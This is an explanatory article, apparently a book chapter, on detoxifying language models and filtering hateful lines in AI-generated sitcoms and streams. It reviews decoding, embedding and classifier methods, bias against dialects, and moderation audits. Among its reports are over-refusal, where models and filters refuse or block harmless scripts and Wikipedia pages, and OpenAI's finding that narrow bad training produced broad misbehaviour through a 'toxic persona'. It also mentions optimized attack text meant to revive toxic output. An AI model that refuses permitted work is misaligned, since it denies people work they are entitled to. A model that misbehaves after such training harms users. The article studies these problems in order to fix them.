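| Before treatment | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| After treatment | 0.224 | 0.206 |
| After more training on 1,000 harmless examples | 0.237 | 0.207 |
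| After more training on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 |
| With attack text added to the prompt | 0.660 | 0.208 |

REPO resisted the attack text, which software had optimized to revive the old behaviour, far better. But training on ten toxic examples undid 29 per cent of its improvement, compared with 46 per cent of DPO's. Ten examples may be enough to teach insults again to a model that knows ordinary English, so this doesn't prove that hidden toxicity had survived REPO.

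A sitcom producer's situation, training a treated model further on clean scripts, is closest to the third row, where both methods kept nearly all of their benefit. But REPO makes a bigot's line and a harmless one look alike inside the model, which could make the model worse at recognizing bigotry in fiction or at writing another character's response to it. The researchers measured quality with Wikipedia text and a general knowledge test, and neither would reveal this problem.

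### Guided decoding with three words

In guided decoding, the software scores the possible next tokens at each step and shifts their probabilities before it draws one.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, and a character has just said "The new neighbours are". A toxicity classifier scores the sentence with each word added in turn, giving a value t between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each word's probability by e^(−βt), where β is the strength of the steering, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

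| Next word | Toxicity score | No steering | β = 5 | β = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friendly | 0.05 | 50% | 77.6% | 97.1% |
| loud | 0.20 | 30% | 22.0% | 2.9% |
| filthy | 0.90 | 20% | 0.4% | almost 0 |

For "filthy" at β = 5, the calculation is 20% × e^(−4.5), or about 0.22 per cent. The three results add up to 50.2 per cent, so the final share of "filthy" is 0.22 / 50.2, or 0.4 per cent.

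Mild steering almost eliminates the hateful word but keeps the comic complaint. Strong steering also eliminates the complaint, because "loud" scores slightly worse than "friendly". Sitcom jokes often rely on characters complaining, so strong steering could leave a show with very few jokes.

### The cost of reward-augmented decoding

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), one of the methods compared with IF-Guide, works this way. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a small GPT-2 model on two million online comments to score text from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). At each step, this model scores the text so far with each of the 20 most likely next tokens added in turn. RAD then adds β times the result to that token's raw score, which has the same effect as the multiplication in the toy example.

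The researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic web prompts.

| Model | β | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | none | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large | 20 | 4.2% | 12.6 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 65B | none | 21.5% | 10.4 | 0.80 |
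| LLaMA 65B | 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 65B | 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 | 0.70 |

With the steering strength β set to 100, GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.384 to 0.148, lower than with any of the retraining methods in the comparison. The loss of fluency was small at that strength but grew quickly at higher values. Steering worked less well on LLaMA. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from the ones their scorer was trained on.

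RAD makes GPT-2 Large take 3.4 times as much computation to run, because the scorer evaluates 20 candidates for every token. The scorer does the same amount of work whatever model it steers, so it adds only 3 per cent to the computation for the much larger LLaMA 65B, which makes speed a minor objection to using RAD with a large model.

A more serious problem for comedy is that the scorer reads only the text written so far. In the restaurant scene, it would steer the model away from Walter's opening remark about immigrants, and his daughter would have nothing to imitate later. Steering inside the model has a similar limitation, although it worked well on some models trained on toxic forum posts.

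### Adjusting the prompt without changing its words

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, February 2026) describes TIDE, a method that needs neither retraining nor a specially trained scorer. TIDE adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, rather than the next-token probabilities.

The software first generates a continuation and has Perspective API score its toxicity. It then makes 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings, adds small random changes to each, and scores the continuations they produce. From these scores it estimates which direction makes the text more toxic:

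g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U

X stands for the original embeddings, U for a random change, μ for its size and Φ for the toxicity of the resulting continuation. If a change raises the toxicity score from 0.70 to 0.75, it counts towards g, and the software moves the embeddings the opposite way. It repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, which takes about three rounds on average for GPT-2 Large. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the adjusted embeddings back into words, they always got the original prompt.

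In GPT-2 Large, 63.9 per cent of the 1,199 provocative prompts led to a toxic continuation. TIDE cut this to 0.3 per cent, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. RAD had almost the same perplexity at β = 50, but 12 per cent of prompts still led to toxic text.

That comparison favours TIDE, because TIDE keeps going until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the researchers then counted Perspective scores above 0.5. When they rescored the text with Detoxify, TIDE's lead nearly vanished for GPT-2 Large (average maximum toxicity of 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 and 0.127), but remained large for Qwen3 4B (0.091 and 0.237).

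TIDE is also slow, averaging nine seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B compared with one second for RAD, although half the prompts took about three seconds or less. The main tests used a setting that makes a model choose the most likely word nearly every time, which, like beam search, is poorly suited to comedy. With ordinary random sampling, TIDE eliminated toxic continuations as measured by Perspective, but GPT-2 Large's perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0 and each round needed 72 continuations instead of nine.

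The experiments tested only models without safety training, so they don't show how much TIDE would add to a model that already has it. A company that rents a model over the internet, as Mismatch Media did, usually can't change the model's embeddings.

### When the score becomes the target

Most of these methods use one toxicity classifier to improve the model and another to measure the improvement, though sometimes the same classifier does both. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable the classifiers' scores are. They applied data filters, guided decoding and an output filter to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, separately and together. With the strictest combination, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 44 to 1 per cent.

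Human raters confirmed that the treated models were less toxic. But they found that most of the continuations that still had very high toxicity scores after strong treatment were acceptable.

As in the Twitter experiment, false positives outnumber correct flags when toxic text is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of toxic lines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 lines are toxic, it flags 80 of those and 9 harmless lines. If treatment leaves only two toxic lines in 1,000, the classifier flags one or two of those and 10 harmless ones, so more than four flags in five are mistakes. A developer who keeps lowering the score is then mostly removing harmless text.

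The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. After the strictest data filter, 30 per cent of the generated texts that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The model predicted text about actresses and actors equally well before filtering, but was worse at predicting text about actresses afterwards. Its predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans.

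Welbl and colleagues also proved that a model can become severely biased while its average prediction score barely changes. Suppose a filter on the model's output discards 99 of every 100 texts that mention an actress. The average penalty per token for such a text rises by at most ln(100) / n, where n is its length in tokens. For a text of 100 tokens that is 0.046, which is small next to the model's usual penalty of about 3.4. A developer who checked only that number could miss that women had almost disappeared from the dialogue.

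### Worse writing for minority speakers

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxification affects a model's handling of different dialects. They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English, and a separate set of harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, a guided-decoding method, raised GPT-2 Medium's perplexity 2.1-fold on the harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

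Stronger steering widened the gap between the dialects. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, the ratio was nearly 400.

The researchers also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked online workers to compare the completions with ordinary GPT-2's. The treated models changed the subject more often when the prompt was in African American English, and some completions were nonsense. So a writer who gives two sitcom characters different dialects might get coherent replies for only one of them.

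Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that the methods rely on. The people who labelled them often misread African American English as toxic, and abusive comments often mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, a successor to Tay, would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

This still matters for newer methods because they use the same kind of data. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's scorer on the collection of comments that Xu and colleagues had used, and did not break their results down by dialect. RAD may have the same fault, which its good average scores would not reveal.

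### Prejudice without slurs

A model that never uses slurs can still treat groups differently. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, the same statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. The traits the models linked with speakers of African American English were more negative than any stereotype of Black Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments. When asked directly about Black people, the models gave much more positive answers. Training on human preferences had widened the gap between their answers to the direct and indirect questions.

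Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted a psychological test of implicit bias in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They gave two names, such as Julia and Ben, to eight models with behaviour training and asked the models to put one name beside each word in a list that included words for home and work. The answers followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Because the test forces a choice between two names, it can't show how often such associations would turn up in a script.

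Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead had a model invent characters, which makes their study closer to sitcom writing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, ChatGPT-4 Turbo supplied 252 names, half of them typically Jewish, for Americans aged 18 to 80. Then, in the role of a novelist, it wrote a 100-word biography for each name. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion before other raters saw the biographies.

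*AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that an AI model rated characters with Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likeable. People in the United States gave similar ratings. When the researchers asked for fictional characters who matched the two profiles, the "Jewish" list included Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone, and the other included Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral gave similar results.

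The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They described a novelist skilled at choosing names to suit characters' personalities, which encourages a model to connect names with traits. A sitcom prompt might do so less directly. But if a prompt gives only a name, such as Larry Feinberg, the model has to supply the personality, and a filter may not flag any single line of the resulting dialogue as prejudiced.

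All three studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

### The "toxic persona"

Behaviour training can also make a model worse in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as health advice, made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. The training had strengthened the "toxic persona", the researchers' name for an internal pattern linked to morally questionable characters. Weakening this pattern reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred good examples also largely restored the model, even when the examples came from a different subject.

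Good behaviour doesn't always spread so easily. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The repair in OpenAI's experiment may have been easier because the model had behaved well before the bad training and only had to recover that behaviour. A model that learned politeness mainly from chatbot conversations has no earlier good behaviour of this kind to recover when it first has to write a stand-up set.

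## Checking generated text before it is shown

The producer of a show can check each line before viewers see it, however the developer trained or steered the model. An output filter works without access to the model's internals, so even a small studio that rents a model over the internet can use one.

### One line through the filter

Suppose a model writes this line for Walter the landlord: "Immigrants are dirty and they steal." The show's software holds the line back and sends it to a classifier, which returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. The categories below are four of the 13 in OpenAI's current moderation model, but the scores and thresholds are invented.

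| Category | Score | Show's threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.93 | 0.50 | Flag |
| Hate with threats | 0.04 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Harassment | 0.58 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Violence | 0.01 | 0.90 | Pass |

The harassment threshold is high because sitcom characters constantly insult each other. One flag is enough to block a line of dialogue. The classifier also returns its own yes-or-no result, but OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

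When a line is flagged, the software can use a stock line instead, ask the model for another, or send the line to a person. Asking for another line works well as long as flagged lines are rare. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of writing one, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. If the scene has turned into a rant and the chance is 50 per cent, the chance of three in a row is one in eight. The software should also delete the rejected line from the text that the model continues, because a hateful line left there makes another more likely. After a few failed attempts, the safest choice is to cut to a new scene.

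### How OpenAI built its classifier

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues describe the moderation tool that OpenAI offered when *Nothing, Forever* launched. They first defined what counts as hateful, ranking threats against a group as the most severe kind, followed by derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. They allowed neutral mentions of a group and quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it.

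People then labelled texts using these definitions. Hateful text made up only 0.17 per cent of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, so a labeller who called everything acceptable would have been right 99.8 per cent of the time. The team therefore audited labellers mainly on texts that they or the classifier had marked as harmful.

Because hateful text was rare, random sampling was also an inefficient way to find training examples. The team scored a large batch of traffic with an early version of the classifier, then chose some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In this selection, 3.09 per cent of the texts were hateful, 18 times the share in the random sample.

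Early versions of the classifier made crude mistakes; one rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The classifier had to learn that neither the group's name nor the insult was hateful by itself.

They measured the effect on real traffic using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the same as the share of test texts that are hateful.

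| Training examples | AUPRC for hate |
| --- | --- |
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 |
| With 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic added as well | 0.843 |

The largest gain came from labelled examples of the kind of text the classifier would be used on. A sitcom producer might similarly gain more from labelling a few thousand of the show's own lines than from any amount of public data. The templates didn't remove the bias completely, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

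### The filters of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI replaced this classifier in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new classifier as more accurate. It is free to use and is still OpenAI's current moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives its AUPRC as 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hate with threats. The 2022 classifier scored 0.797 and 0.727 on what appears to be the same set of public texts. The newer model may not be worse, because OpenAI changed its definitions in between, but these figures are not evidence of progress on English hate speech.

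Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are language models that developers can download and run themselves. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists hate as one of the model's 14 categories.

The filter Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. It blocks controversial text in strict mode and allows it in loose mode. To create examples of controversial text, the Qwen team trained a strict model and a lenient one and chose texts on which they disagreed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts hate speech in a broad category called "Unethical Acts", together with stereotypes, insults and misinformation about ethics. A sitcom producer therefore can't use the category to block hate while allowing insults.

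OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, lets developers write their own rules. The model takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that most other classifiers are not given a policy and instead infer one from thousands of labelled examples. A producer could write, "Flag lines that demean a group, unless the scene makes the speaker the target of the joke," and change the rule later without retraining the model.

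Two public tests allow a rough comparison. One uses texts that OpenAI published in 2022, and the other, ToxicChat, uses messages that people sent to a chatbot. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and they cover all kinds of harm.

| Filter | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 |
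| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) and the others from the Qwen team. OpenAI's model had an advantage on the first test because it was given OpenAI's own policies, which are close to the rules used to label the test. Qwen3Guard's two rows show that its score depends heavily on how harm is defined. Strict mode does badly here, but on Aegis, a test with stricter labels, it scores 91.4 and loose mode scores 76.0.

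Developers also get different results when they test the same filters. In Meta's own tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 scored 8 F1 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on English text. The Qwen team found that version 3 did better on replies written by language models, averaging 70.7 compared with 67.5 for version 4.

Of these developers, only OpenAI gives a separate accuracy figure for hate, and only for its moderation model. Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 are averages over 13 categories. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard has rows labelled "hate", but they measure how safely the model answers when used as a chatbot, not how well it recognizes hate speech. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model matched every label under several policies for 46.3 per cent of texts. This score is low partly because a single wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong.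 A model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every text is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For some subjects, it first runs a small, fast classifier, and a reasoning model then reviews only the text it flags. In some recent launches, this reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power.

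### The end of Perspective API

Much of the research on toxic output, including RealToxicityPrompts, relied on Perspective API, which Google will close at the end of December 2026. Google stopped accepting new requests for access in February and is not helping users move to another service.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

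Google also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in another benchmark. Toxicity figures from different years, such as those for Davinci in 2020 and for newer models, are therefore not safe to compare unless all the text was scored at the same time.

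Google adjusted Perspective's scores to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of lines with that score are toxic. The classifier also processed only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can keep studying them. Researchers can't use the archive to score a new model's output, so they will need another classifier, and their results won't be exactly comparable with a decade of earlier ones.

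The remaining services can change too. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, said thresholds set for one version should work very similarly with later ones, but OpenAI's current guide warns that they may need adjusting. A show that relies on a threshold should keep a few hundred labelled lines and rerun them from time to time.

### Why most flags are wrong

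A hypothetical company's AI shows produce 100,000 lines a day, of which 100 are hateful. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the hateful lines and lets 10 through. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless lines, or 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, about 4 per cent, are correct.

In general, if a share p of the lines is hateful, and the filter catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flags that are right is

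rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, with invented but plausible rates for the same filter.

| Threshold | Hateful lines stopped | Hateful lines missed | False positives | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 97 | 3 | 5,994 | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 0.80 | 70 | 30 | 300 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 67% |

The best row depends on what happens to a flagged line. If the software writes another, the 1,998 false positives do little harm, since 98 per cent of the harmless lines go out untouched. If a person has to spend 20 seconds on each flagged line, the 2,088 flags take more than 11 hours a day, and a reviewer who finds that 96 of every 100 are harmless may start approving them without much thought. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flags 11 per cent of harmless text in Meta's tests. At that rate the company would get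 about 11,000 false positives a day, although ordinary sitcom lines are probably easier to judge than Meta's test material.

A second check can remove most of the false positives. If a slower model with the same error rates as the first reads only the 2,088 flagged lines, it would confirm 81 of the hateful lines and about 40 of the harmless ones, so two thirds of the final flags would be right. However, nine more hateful lines would be broadcast. These figures depend on the two models making unrelated mistakes, which is less likely if they learned from similar data.

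How often a filter's flags are right also depends on the type of scene. If 5 per cent of the lines in a rant-like stand-up set are hateful, 70 per cent of the original filter's flags in that set are right. A producer could reasonably use a lower threshold for stand-up than for scenes in the apartment.

### Filtering dialogue as it happens

A scripted show that doesn't answer its viewers can avoid most of the problems of live filtering by generating each scene a few minutes before it airs. The software writes a whole scene, checks it, and only then animates it. A character who talks with viewers has to reply within a second or two, and the check takes part of that time.

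Many systems shorten the wait for a response by sending out each token as soon as the model produces it. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the whole text is complete, so a developer who uses them to check text before it is shown has to hold it back until then. Checking text after it is shown is acceptable on a website that can delete a message, but viewers of a live show will already have heard the line.

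Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that judges each token as it appears. To train it, the Qwen team had to find where each harmful reply became harmful. They cut each reply after every token and had several models continue it. A point counted as unsafe if at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and if another model agreed that the text up to that point was already unsafe. The filter flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms.

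In about 86 per cent of 813 test replies, the first flag fell in the sentence that human readers had picked. The largest streaming model scored slightly lower than the version that reads the whole reply, with an average F1 of 81.1 on English replies compared with 83.9. A flag in the right sentence can still come too late if the character has already spoken half of it. Delaying the voice by one sentence would solve this in most cases.

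*Kelp* (2025) describes another streaming filter and a benchmark that pairs each language model's own replies with labels for harm. Developers can use the benchmark to train a filter for the model they run.

Unfinished sentences are especially hard to judge in comedy, because the end of a line often changes its meaning. One of Walter's neighbours might say, "Immigrants are dirty, according to a man who washes his socks in the sink." A filter that reads the whole line might recognize that the joke is on Walter, but a streaming filter, which checks text as it is generated, may stop the line at "dirty".

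Prejudice can also span several lines. A diner can't find his wallet. His friend mentions that the new waiter is from Guatemala. "Say no more," the diner replies. None of these lines is an attack by itself, so a filter that scores lines one at a time will pass them all. The software can catch the exchange by sending the filter the last five or six lines together. But then a hateful line that the show has deliberately allowed, such as Walter's, will be included in several more checks and may cause the replies to it to be flagged too.

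### Neuro-sama and ai_sponge

Neuro-sama, an animated AI character created by a British programmer known as Vedal, plays games, sings and talks with viewers on Twitch. It began speaking on stream on 19 December 2022 and made a remark denying the Holocaust nine days later. Vedal told Kotaku that he had improved the filter to keep the character off that subject, had begun selecting its training data by hand, and was moderating the viewers' chat. Twitch still banned the channel for two weeks on 11 January 2023 for "hateful conduct". Vedal said that Twitch had not said which remark led to the ban, though most observers assumed it was the one about the Holocaust.

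A filter that blocks a whole subject is easy to build, but it also stops the character from saying that the Holocaust happened. Neuro-sama's filter now replaces a blocked reply with the word "filtered", so the audience can tell that something was blocked. Unlike writing a new reply, this adds no delay. It suits a character whose viewers know that it is a machine, but it would be odd in the middle of a sitcom scene. Vedal can switch off any of the filters and has not explained how the language model works, so outsiders can't measure how many hateful replies the filters stop.

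The makers of ai_sponge, a parody of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, took more risks with the model's input by letting viewers influence the dialogue through unrestricted suggestions on Discord. The stream began on Twitch on 5 March 2023, and Twitch briefly took it down within 48 hours. It got into trouble repeatedly, mostly for sexual dialogue rather than hate speech, and the original channel eventually disappeared from both Twitch and YouTube. Its operator stayed anonymous and never named the software, so it is unclear whether the show had an output filter. Screening the suggestions would have been a sensible first step, since a toxic prompt makes toxic output much more likely and leaves an output filter with more to catch.

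### When the filter doesn't answer

A filter can also fail to return any result. OpenAI's guide warns that a response may contain an error message where the scores should be. A program that checks only for a flag will find none and show the text, which developers call failing open. A program that fails closed withholds the text until it has a score.

If the company that generates 100,000 lines a day runs for an hour without the filter, about 4,200 lines go unchecked, and about four of them are hateful. With the filter working, a hateful line gets through roughly every two and a half hours. Failing closed, which means showing nothing while the filter is down, prevents the extra hateful lines but leaves the screen empty for an hour. Keeping a stock of scenes that people have already approved avoids both problems, and text takes little storage space.

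A filter that nobody has connected returns no errors, so neither rule helps. A developer can detect this by sending a test line that the filter should flag, before launch and every few minutes afterwards, and can stop the show if the line isn't flagged. The first such test would have revealed the missing filter on *Nothing, Forever*.

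## Where filters misjudge fiction, dialect and identity

Even a working filter can misread a scene, because a classifier usually receives only a piece of text and the same words can serve different purposes. In these invented cases, every speaker says, "Immigrants are dirty."

| Speaker and scene | What the line does |
| --- | --- |
| Walter the landlord, to a waiter | Attacks the waiter's group |
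| The waiter, telling the manager what happened | Quotes the attack |
| Walter's daughter, in her father's voice | Mocks Walter |
| A second waiter, wiping up the soup Walter has spilled | Answers Walter with sarcasm |

Members of insulted groups have reclaimed some insults as signs of pride or friendship. To interpret a line containing an insult, a listener needs to know who is speaking, to whom, how the two are related and what the speaker is trying to do. In comedy, the venue and the audience matter too.

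The software that generates a sitcom has some of the context a filter needs, because it keeps track of the characters and the scene. It can pass that information to a filter that accepts written instructions, but a classifier trained on isolated comments may not be able to use it.

HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, pairs attacks with harmless sentences that contain the same word, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the four classifiers in the original test got only about 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless reclaimed-slur sentences right. The same classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because people often swear in friendly comments, so the training examples included plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

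### One hundred television shows

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested OpenAI's filter on television scripts. They chose 100 of the most-watched shows in the United States and collected up to three synopses of every first-season episode, ranging from a single sentence to a scene-by-scene account. This gave them 3,309 synopses of 1,392 episodes. They replaced most of the names with labels such as "Character A" to make the models less likely to recall the episode. They then asked the models for a long script with substantial dialogue. They also found 81 real scripts from the same shows, nearly all for pilot episodes.

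| Scripts | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

The filter flagged half of the real scripts with a TV-PG rating, which warns only that a show may not suit younger children. Most flags were for violence. The shows with the highest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*. A filter is correct to label a fight scene as violent, but blocking every flagged script would be a mistake. A producer who wants fight scenes can ignore the violence category.

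Generated scripts for comedies had some of the lowest scores. Scripts for animated shows scored higher, mainly for harassment. These shows included *The Simpsons*, *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, whose characters constantly insult each other.

Scores for hate were very low in both real and generated scripts. Mahomed and colleagues suggest that either television contains little hate or the filter is bad at finding it. The scores may also be low because a few hateful lines have little effect on the score of a whole script. In the Hamburg study of six films, only 3 per cent of lines were hateful, even though the researchers chose several of the films for their racist characters.

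### Were the real scripts really worse?

The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test with the same instructions. A script 20 times as long has many more places where something could trigger the filter, so the large gap between real and generated scripts may not mean that GPT writes much tamer television than people do.

Suppose a filter checked scripts in pieces of 576 words and flagged a script if any piece failed. If each piece had an 18.6 per cent chance of failing, the rate for GPT-3.5's scripts, about 98 per cent of full-length scripts would fail. For 69 per cent of the real scripts to fail, only about 6 per cent of their pieces would need to, so a piece of a real script would be flagged less often than a GPT-3.5 script of the same length. The researchers submitted whole scripts, so this calculation doesn't describe what OpenAI's filter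 did, but it shows that length alone could account for the gap.

The filter's scores varied slightly from run to run, so the researchers checked each script repeatedly, but they checked each real script 60 times and each generated script only 20 times. In a preliminary test, they treated a script as flagged if any run flagged it. If they used the same rule for the main results, a script with a 2 per cent chance of being flagged on each run would have a 70 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 60 runs, but only a 33 per cent chance in 20.

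There is better evidence that the models toned down the stories. The filter flagged prompts containing the longest synopses more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, so GPT-4 probably left out some of the violence or sex. Some of its scripts also included a refusal to write the requested material.

OpenAI replaced this version of the filter within weeks of the test. Mahomed and colleagues saw major changes in early trials of the next version, so their percentages don't apply to the filter developers use now.

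### Plots about men, Muslims and gay people

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested whether filters wrongly flag text about some groups more often than others. They used five filters and more than half a million texts, mostly online comments. They also collected thousands of film and television plots, and counted a plot as acceptable if the film or show was rated suitable for viewers aged 13 or 14.

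For each group, they divided the filter's false-positive rate by its rate for all texts. A result of 2 means the filter wrongly flagged text about that group twice as often as text overall. For the filters from Google and its Jigsaw unit, which return scores, they compared typical scores instead. The table shows the worst result for each filter. "Plots" includes a smaller set of texts that OpenAI had published.

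| Filter | Comments and posts | Plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.2 | Men, 5.1 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | White people, 2.0 | Men, 3.0 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.3 | Non-Christian religions, 2.4 |
| Google Cloud | Non-Christian religions, 1.2 | Non-Christian religions, 3.6 |
| Perspective API | LGBT people, 1.6 | Men, 1.2 |

OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged only about 3 per cent of all acceptable plots, so the figure for men is around 15 per cent. Claude's was about 25 per cent. These results don't necessarily reflect a bias against men, because violence was the most common theme in a sample of wrongly flagged plots, and stories about men may have more fighting in them. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a group's effect from the kinds of stories people tell about it.

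One test for false positives in OpenAI's filter used short phrases that differed only in the group they named. OpenAI had trained the filter on similar templates, which fixed most of the problem, and it wrongly flagged almost none of the phrases about most groups. But it still had a serious fault with one group, flagging harmless phrases about LGBT people at 3.6 times the overall rate.

Filters also made different errors for different groups, tending to flag text about disability for self-harm and text about non-Christian religions for hate. A self-harm filter could therefore remove lines from a sitcom character who uses a wheelchair, and the producer might not think to check that category for bias.

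### Results from newer systems

More recent tests used encyclopaedia pages and short statements, which are easier to compare than scripts but less informative about fiction. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues gave 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's current filter and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. The systems flagged or refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of the pages. GPT-5 refused fewer pages than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

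These rates are low, and some of the refusals had nothing to do with the subject. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the length of the page as the reason. But the tests also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion that September. A similar change could suddenly prevent a show about current events from continuing a storyline.

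Different companies' systems also classify hate speech differently. In a comparison described by the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on sentences that combined a group, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call for harm. Results were more consistent for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about education, class or personal interests. A producer who changes supplier may therefore find that the new system classifies jokes about graduates or golfers differently.

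### Comedians and refused monologues

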